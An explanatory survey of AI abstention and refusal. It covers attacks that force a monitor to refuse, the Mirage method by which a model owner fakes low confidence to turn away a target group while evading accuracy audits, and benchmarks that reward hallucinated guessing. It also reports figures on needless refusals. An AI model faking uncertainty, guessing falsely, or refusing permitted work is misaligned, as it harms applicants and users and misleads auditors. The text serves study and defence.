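An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can make a system refuse nearly everything. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, which passes doubtful cases to human planners. An attacker with access to the sensors could force the monitor to refuse 96.1% of queries. The agent then makes no errors, but the planners have to do almost all its work. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that human review often costs orders of magnitude more than running the model, so an adversary can overload a system by triggering many reviews.

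This attack is at least easy to detect, because it raises the refusal rate far above normal. Extra refusals are much harder to notice when they affect only a few people, especially if the system's owner is causing them.

### A lender that invents doubt

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to turn away a particular group. Rejecting these applicants openly could lead to charges of discrimination, so the lender makes its model report low confidence about them, then sends them into a long review or keeps asking for documents until they give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can present the refusals as caution.

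An attack called Mirage shows that a model's owner can use refusal to turn away a target group. The owner starts with a calibrated model and trains it further. For most people, this training rewards accurate predictions. For the target group, it pushes the model towards nearly even odds, with slightly more weight on the right answer. A lender's model choosing between "will repay" and "will not repay" might then give the right answer a probability of 60%. A rule that refuses everyone below 70% would turn the whole group away, although the lender would still know which of them would probably repay.

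Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on two datasets of personal records. In Credit, the model predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the target group is people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home improvement loan. In Adult, it predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the target group is married people in professional jobs.

| | Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
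| Target group's share of the data | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Accuracy for everyone, before and after | 91.7%, 91.8% | 85.0%, 84.9% |
| Accuracy for the target group, before and after | 93.6%, 93.7% | 76.3%, 76.3% |
| Confidence that the attack aims for | 60% | 55% |
| Average calibration error, before and after | 0.9%, 2.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% |
| Calibration gap in the targeted range of confidence, after | 11.4% | 9.2% |

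An accuracy audit would not detect this attack, even if it examined the target group separately. Only a calibration check would reveal it, because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies.

### Auditing a model that the owner keeps secret

A lender usually won't give an auditor its model, and the auditor can't simply trust the scores the lender reports. Rabanser and colleagues propose a remedy called Confidential Guardian, which uses a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information.

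The audit has four steps:

1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which prevents it from substituting another one later.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of people whose outcomes are known. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the committed model produced each result.
3. The protocol sorts the hidden results into ranges of confidence and calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range.
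4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a published tolerance.

Without the calibration check, proving that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough, because the model itself could have been built to report falsely low confidence for a chosen group. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can do this to a standard type of neural network without changing its outputs for anyone else.

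Checking each range separately also matters, because the average calibration error hides harm to small groups. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 1% to 3%. At 3%, both manipulated models would pass, despite gaps of 11.4% and 9.2% in the targeted ranges. In Credit, the target group is only 2.2% of the data, so a gap of 34 points between its accuracy and the intended confidence would add only about 0.7 points to the average. The actual rise was larger, so the attack probably disturbed other people's scores too.

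A lender could use a milder attack that is harder to detect, but it would be less effective. When the attack on Credit aimed for a confidence of 90% instead of 60%, the gap in the targeted range shrank to 4.2%, while the overlap between the target group's confidence scores and everyone else's grew from 12% to 49%. With that much overlap, a threshold that refused the group would also turn away many customers the lender wanted.

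The audit is practical for small models. On a laptop, auditing the Credit model took 0.42 seconds per person, or about an hour for the 9,000 people in the reference data. Auditing a model that predicts age from photographs would take an estimated 333 seconds per face, or 18 days for the 4,741 faces in its test.

### What the audit can miss

The reference data must include enough of the people the lender targets, but the auditor does not know who they are. The attack became steadily harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the target group from the reference data. The Credit data contained about 194 people from the target group. If a lender singled out one applicant in a thousand, a random sample of 9,000 would contain about nine of these applicants. *FairZK* (2025) raises the same problem for cryptographic proofs of fairness, which may not hold beyond the dataset the prover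 used.

Small samples also cause false alarms. If 100 people fall in a range where the model's true accuracy is 60%, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points by chance. To use a 3-point tolerance without often failing honest lenders, an auditor needs about 1,000 people in that range.

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence in its predictions for 100 people, 19 of whom belong to the target group. If it is right about 94% of those 19 and 52% of the other 81, its overall accuracy is 60% and the lender passes the calibration check. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose this, but only for groups the auditor thought to check.

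Distribution shift can look like manipulation, for example when a lender calibrated its model before a recession and the auditor uses data from after it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish the two, and they treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. Shift often makes models overconfident while Mirage makes them underconfident, so the direction of the gap is useful evidence. It isn't conclusive, because some image models are underconfident even on familiar data when nobody has manipulated them. A dishonest lender could exploit this ambiguity by blaming the economy. Unduly low confidence scores harm applicants equally whether or not anyone intended them, and the lender should have to correct them in either case.

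*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that cryptographic audits usually depend on the model provider's active cooperation, so a regulator would probably need the power to make the lender take part. The lender must commit to its model before it sees the reference data, or it could train the model to behave well on the people in that data. A successful audit protects real applicants only if the lender also proves that the same model produced their scores.

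### Who pays for a refusal

In the malware examples, a refusal takes up the time of the operator's analyst. When a lender refuses to decide, the applicant goes without the money, and when a hospital's system refuses to read a scan, the patient waits for a doctor. The operator chooses the threshold, but the harm may fall mostly on the applicant or patient.

Under Chow's rule, with the first section's losses of 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, the lender should refuse to decide when the model's confidence is below 90%. If each refusal also causes the applicant a loss of 2, the total loss from a refusal is 3, and the lender should decide whenever confidence is at least 70%. The lender refuses to decide cases between 70% and 90% confidence only because it ignores the applicant's loss.

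Even when no one misuses refusal, it can help some groups less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets they tested but helped the groups with the lowest accuracy least. On a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, refusing half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, abstention lowered the worst group's accuracy.

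One medical example involves fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients may be undiagnosed, so they have the most to gain from a correct reading. Refusing doubtful scans did not reliably help them, because the model was often confident when it missed the fluid. Abstention did help every group when models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups, but this requires knowing each person's group during training.

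A calibration audit would not prevent unequal refusals either. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, estimates that random error in credit scores is about twice as large for minority applicants as for others, and that this accounts for roughly half of the estimated disparities in access to credit. The error comes mainly from the information in credit reports, so better scoring methods may not be enough to fix it. A model that reported its uncertainty accurately would have lower confidence in its predictions for these applicants and refuse them more often. Applicants who are refused a loan then have less chance to build the credit record that would make later predictions more certain.

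Regulators could make both problems more visible by counting refusals and abandoned reviews together with rejections when they compare groups. A lender would then gain much less by labeling a rejection "uncertainty", and the same figures would include the unequal effects of genuine uncertainty.

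## Language models that answer when they should decline

Unlike the lender in the last section, which gained by refusing too often, language models usually refuse too rarely. When asked for a fact that was missing from their training, they often give a specific, plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

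They argue that learning from text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### Why learning from text produces errors

Calibration does not prevent a language model from giving wrong answers unless the model can also abstain. Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the text a model learned to predict. If the model has learned how birthdays work in general, it will give each of the 365 dates about the same probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because each date is right about once in 365 times. But if the model names a date, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

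Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones in an equal mixture of the two. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. They prove that

share of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the simpler task − small corrections

One correction is a calibration gap, which ordinary training keeps small, and the other is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. If there is no pattern to learn, the error rate on the simpler task can approach one half, so nearly all the output can be false.

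"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often a model will get facts such as birthdays wrong, using a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text repeats them many times.

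This result applies only to the first stage of training. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, points out in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because later training can teach a model to abstain.

### Why guessing scores better

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining, however unsure the model is: a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns zero. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer judged fair despite factual errors.

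*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the same answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
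| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes more than three times as many errors as the other model. Developers use accuracy scores to choose their data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model decline more often when it doesn't know the answer can appear to make it worse.

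### Stating the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence target t and write the scoring rule into the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. Answering at 90% confidence is worth 0.6 points on average, answering at 60% loses 0.6, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9.

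This is Chow's rule written as exam marks, and some school exams have used similar penalties. The new step is telling the model the penalty. Without that information, a model that is 60% confident has no basis for deciding whether to answer. When the penalty is stated, testers can ask the same questions at several values of t and check that the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

Testing refusals directly also avoids a weakness of testing stated confidence. A model can have a calibration error of zero while giving only false answers, as long as it always reports 0% confidence.

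The main drawback is that users rarely state a penalty. A model may correctly decline to answer when a test question includes a warning that errors lose 3 points, then guess when a nurse asks the same question without the warning. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, which Kalai and colleagues accept as a simplification. Their argument that tests cause hallucinations to persist is mostly about incentives and is convincing, but they do not show what would have happened if the popular tests had been scored differently.

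### How recent models do when errors cost points

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the answers inconsistent. The scores are in points per question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same answers, errors cost 1 | Model told that errors cost 1 | Told, with safeguard |
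|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The test described the rule to the models in an equivalent form, as partial credit for declining.)

Stating the rule helped every model, so part of the problem was that they had been answering as if errors carried no penalty. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. Either they still answered many questions with far less confidence than these penalties required, or their confidence was badly wrong.

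The first two columns also show how much each model declined when nobody mentioned a penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and got about 30% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% and got 28% wrong, because it could answer many more of the questions correctly. A low error rate can come from knowledge or from caution, and a single score does not show which.

The website Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for slightly newer models, taken from spring 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5. If these figures are right, models of similar general ability differed greatly in how often they declined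 when they didn't know the answer. All the models named here have since had successors, so the scores describe the models of early 2026 only.

### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, even if the model does not know it. Other questions have none, or cannot be answered as asked. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions of this sort, which they sort into six kinds:

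- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the question leaves out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight
- it is unclear what the user is asking for

One study tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each one declined when it should have. Another language model judged whether each response counted as declining. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

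The best models were nearly perfect at declining on one set of questions with no known answer. On MediQ, a medical dataset, models hardly ever declined when they should have. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison of training methods will probably stay relevant for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct refusals by 24% on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When the researchers deleted necessary facts from mathematics problems, the models often made up the missing facts and used them to solve the problem. Letting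 one model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its refusals stayed the same or became rarer. More reasoning had mixed effects on o1.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem can be solved, but the models still fail to decline unsolvable ones. Models therefore seem to have more trouble declining these problems than recognizing them.

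Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training makes reasoning models worse at declining. These models learn from problems with checkable answers and, as on most tests, earn credit for a right answer but none for declining. The researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, at successive stages of training and found that it declined less reliably after the stage that used this reward. This supports the argument about incentives more directly than a survey of tests can, because it shows behaviour changing when the reward is applied. They also found that an instruction describing when to decline helped all kinds of models do so without causing many more mistaken refusals, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning.

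### What a certified threshold promises

An operator who does not trust a model's own refusals can add an external confidence threshold. In October 2026, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested how well such thresholds hold up under distribution shift (*SHIFT-JEV*). The language models they tested choose from a fixed list of options, as when software sorts customer messages by topic, and give each option a probability.

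To certify a threshold, the operator sets a cap on selective risk, here 10%, and tests candidate thresholds on labelled examples, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the operator uses the errors among the answered examples to calculate a 90% confidence upper limit on the true error rate. If the model answers 100 examples and gets five wrong, this limit is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With six wrong, the limit is about 10.3%, so the threshold fails. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model declines to answer anything.

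The certificate means that if future inputs are exchangeable with the labelled examples, there is at least a 90% chance that the error rate among answered inputs is at most 10%. This guarantee does not apply to individual answers, to subgroups of inputs on which the model does worse, or to inputs from a different source. It also does not set a minimum share of inputs that the model must answer.

Saeed and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They used nine shifted test sets and three training runs, for 27 tests per model. The shifts included new subjects, changed base rates, requests that fitted no option, and reworded or reordered options.

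| Method, with a 10% target | Tests over 10% (0.6B) | Coverage (0.6B) | Tests over 10% (4B) | Coverage (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system, certified | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

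(The conformal method answers only when its set contains a single option. It controls the hit rate, not selective risk, so its poor showing is no surprise.)

Certification allows one threshold in ten to fail even without a shift, so two or three failures in 27 would not be alarming. But failures come in clusters, because each training run uses its thresholds on all nine test sets. Five of the six failures for the full system on the larger model came from a single run, and an operator, who deploys only one model, could easily have ended up with the model from that run.

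The first two methods rank errors almost equally well within each test set, yet on the smaller model one exceeded the cap three times as often as the other. Good ranking within each kind of input is not enough if the scores are not comparable between kinds. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a given probability means something different with four options than with 77. The learned score accounts for the number of options, so the same threshold is more likely to work for both.

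No confidence threshold made the answers reliable in the hardest cases. On two test sets with many options, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even the most confident 5% of its decisions. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the full system declined only about 40% of the time. On the larger model, the rate varied from 14% to 72% between training runs.

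With a target error rate of 5%, the full system never exceeded the target, but only because it refused all the shifted inputs on the smaller model and nearly 99% on the larger one. There were too few labelled examples to certify such a low error rate. For instance, a set of 100 answered examples passes with one error but fails with two.

Monitoring the input stream can help an operator notice that a certificate has lapsed. Changes in base rates did not affect the models' confidence, but a test that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of complete changes, typically after about 36 inputs. Applying a stricter threshold after an alarm helped less. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the share of input streams that exceeded the cap fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

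None of these shifts was adversarial, and the certificate would not limit the damage from an attacker who searched for the model's confident errors. Larger models may do better than the small ones tested.

### Declining in the middle of a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it reaches a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for stopping the model early and declining to answer. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining earns partial credit, as "I don't know" would, at a value in between that the operator chooses. After each word or word fragment, the system estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, and it stops when this probability falls below the value of declining.

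Suppose declining is worth 0.3 and a problem starts with a 50% chance of success. After a few lines, the chance is equally likely to rise to 80% or fall to 20%. A system that decides only at the start will continue, for an expected score of 0.5. A system that can also stop later will finish the promising attempts and abandon the others, for an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. It also saves the work of completing half the attempts.

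The rule can stop too soon when the chance of success is low but may still rise. If the chance is 28%, the rule stops and scores 0.3. But if the chance will be either 56% or zero after the next line of reasoning, with equal probability, waiting for that line before deciding would score 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.43 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, their rule never does worse than either always answering or deciding at the start whether to answer. The rule is optimal only if the underlying model already answers as well as it could.

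The estimates come from a small network trained on the model's internal states. Every point in a completed solution is labeled right or wrong according to whether its final answer was correct. The tests covered two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench).

| Competition problems | No refusal | Best rival method, refusing 90% | Stopping mid-reasoning, refusing 90% |
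|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, accuracy on answered problems | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on answered problems | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On average, the system stopped in the first half of the reasoning. Refusing before any reasoning saves more text, but the extra reasoning let the system choose much better which problems to refuse. When it refused 10% of problems, stopping midway saved 63% to 86% as much text as refusing the same share at the outset, and when it refused 90%, stopping midway saved 92% to 95% as much.

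These tests fixed the share of problems to decline, so only the ranking of the estimates mattered. Davidov and colleagues had to recalibrate the estimates before applying a fixed threshold for declining, such as 0.3.

### The cost of refusing too much

High accuracy on the answered questions can hide many needless refusals. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 43 of every 100 competition problems. When the system refused 90 and answered ten, it got about nine right, so it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 56 wrong ones. That tradeoff is reasonable when an error is much worse than a refusal, but not when a student just wants help with homework.

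The double-answer safeguard in the SimpleQA tests allows the same comparison for the larger models. These are approximate changes per 100 questions, when nobody had told the models about a penalty.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Penalty at which the safeguard breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
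| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The safeguard is therefore worth using even if a wrong answer is only half as bad as a right answer is good. It looks worst for Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer the most questions correctly and so could lose the most right answers by declining.

GPT-5-mini's own refusals were better targeted. When told to make its best guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only six more right. Since fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was correct, declining those questions was sensible at almost any penalty for wrong answers.

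Kirichenko and colleagues also found that when models declined to answer, they were usually right to do so. How often refusals are right depends on the share of questions that have no answer. If half of 1,000 questions have no answer, a model that correctly declines 250 of them and wrongly declines 28 others is right in 90% of its refusals, and it has refused 6% of the answerable questions. In ordinary use, where perhaps one question in 20 has no answer, the same refusal rates would produce more needless refusals than justified ones, which is the same base-rate problem as with the Patriot's missile labels.

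It is less clear whether a model that has learned to judge its own confidence can do so in unfamiliar subjects. The network that Davidov and colleagues trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on competition problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse, but both tests were within mathematics. Training models to state their confidence, as CALIBER does, also helped on unfamiliar questions but left gaps. The SHIFT-JEV system did not transfer well to a different family of models. On Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, its additional signals raised the error rate among answered inputs from 5.2% to 7.9%.

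None of these experiments included a user who argues with the model's refusal. The closest evidence is a test in which an instruction to guess cut GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 63.2% to 1.5%. The model was right to comply in that test, because errors carried no penalty. But the result also shows that one sentence can remove a refusal, and a user who is in a hurry, or who wants a confident answer to show someone else, can write that sentence too.

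## How people treat confident AI answers: experiments and a 2026 military incident

A language model's guess does less harm if the reader knows when to say "I don't know" instead of repeating it. Most plans for using AI in high-stakes work depend on someone doing this. In experiments published in July 2026, people rarely did, even when wrong answers lost them money. In spring 2026, a false report prepared with the help of AI nearly led armed US personnel to board a Chinese ship.

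### Five experiments with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank counted as declining, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. Some participants worked without AI, and the rest could see answers from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash.

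The researchers chose questions about minor details that the model would get wrong. People seldom write about such details, so the model tended to give a made-up answer. For example, it answered that Monica, a character in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, drives a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got Monica's car wrong but often got the other questions right, so the researchers used a weaker model.

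In the first experiment (1a), participants queried the model live, and about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments avoided these failures by showing one of three stored answers. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, these participants saw a reminder of this rule at every question. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

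| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
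| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

These figures are shares of all the questions, so we can also calculate coverage and selective risk from them. In experiment 3, unpaid participants without AI answered 68% of the questions and got 59% of those answers wrong. With AI, they answered 98% and got 89% wrong. The share of questions answered correctly fell by more than half, so the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right on their own, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped.

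Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time. Averages can match this closely even when confidence on individual questions is badly off, and the scale did not ask for a probability. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were right.

### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made people somewhat more careful. When AI was available, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. In experiments 3 and 4, it also raised the share of refusals by 6 points. Participants asked for advice slightly less often, with the average falling from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3.

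The researchers predicted that payment would increase refusals less when AI was available. None of the three experiments supported this. Payment and AI seemed to affect refusals independently, and AI had a much larger effect.

Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they think they have more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants with AI in experiment 3 got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. But the sums were small, and larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation might have more effect.

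### What follows when the advice is always bad

People often defer to AI because it is usually right, so an ordinary experiment can't easily distinguish blind trust from sensible reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design solves this problem because the tool they use is nearly always wrong, so nobody can sensibly delegate to it.

That argument is only partly convincing, because the participants didn't know the tool was nearly always wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot gets 70% of film questions right, and who assumed this one was equally good, would expect to earn an average of 4 cents a question by following it. That assumption is fairly reasonable, since the newer models got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore show that people failed to notice bad advice, which is a different fault from trusting AI more than its record deserves.

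The design also cannot show how much harm AI advice does overall. If the advice had been mostly right, the same fall in refusals would have produced more right answers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals fall as far with reliable advice. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so some of the effect may come from seeing an answer from any source.

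Consistently wrong advice is a realistic test for a system with an adversary, though, because attackers concentrate on inputs where the system is confidently wrong. The operator then gets a series of bad answers from a system they learned to trust on ordinary inputs.

Earlier work found a similar pattern. In *Thinking—fast, slow, and artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were accurate. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed this pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Unlike the film experiments, their study did not record refusals.

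### Friend-or-foe decisions and mammograms

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to national security than film trivia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some staff more likely to over-rely on AI, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were members of the public, and no real aircraft were at risk.

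*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional experience helps people judge AI advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate breast images on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

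| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong on 30% of images, but a lower error rate would make the problem harder to see. If 2% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced group's overall accuracy would be 78.5%, about one point lower than if every suggestion were right. A hospital that tracked average accuracy could easily miss that its radiologists were correcting few of the system's errors.

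### Whether it helps to show doubt

An AI system that abstains can hand the case to a person without comment, with a notice that it declined, with its best guess, or with both. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) compared these options in an early study in which people looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had declined but did not see its guess.

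The likely reason is that a system declines the cases where its guesses are worst. Showing the guess gives the person a poor starting point, while saying only that the AI declined gives them a reason to look harder. Operators may be uncomfortable withholding a guess that the system has already made.

Systems that don't abstain can still express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted many wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

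A numerical confidence score helps only if it is accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that miscalibrated scores led to worse decisions and that people had trouble noticing the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the scores were. People then recognised the bad scores, but they trusted the AI so much less that they rejected good advice as well, and their decisions did not improve.

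In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made users more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

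These trials suggest that showing people an AI's uncertainty is useful, although none of them eliminated over-reliance. In the trials, the decision-maker saw the uncertainty directly, but in a large organisation an AI's answer may pass through several documents first, and the writer of any of them can leave out the warning.

### The report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen described such a case for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

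Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events according to CNN's sources:

1. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
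4. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the error and called the operation off.

The evidence for these events is uneven. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

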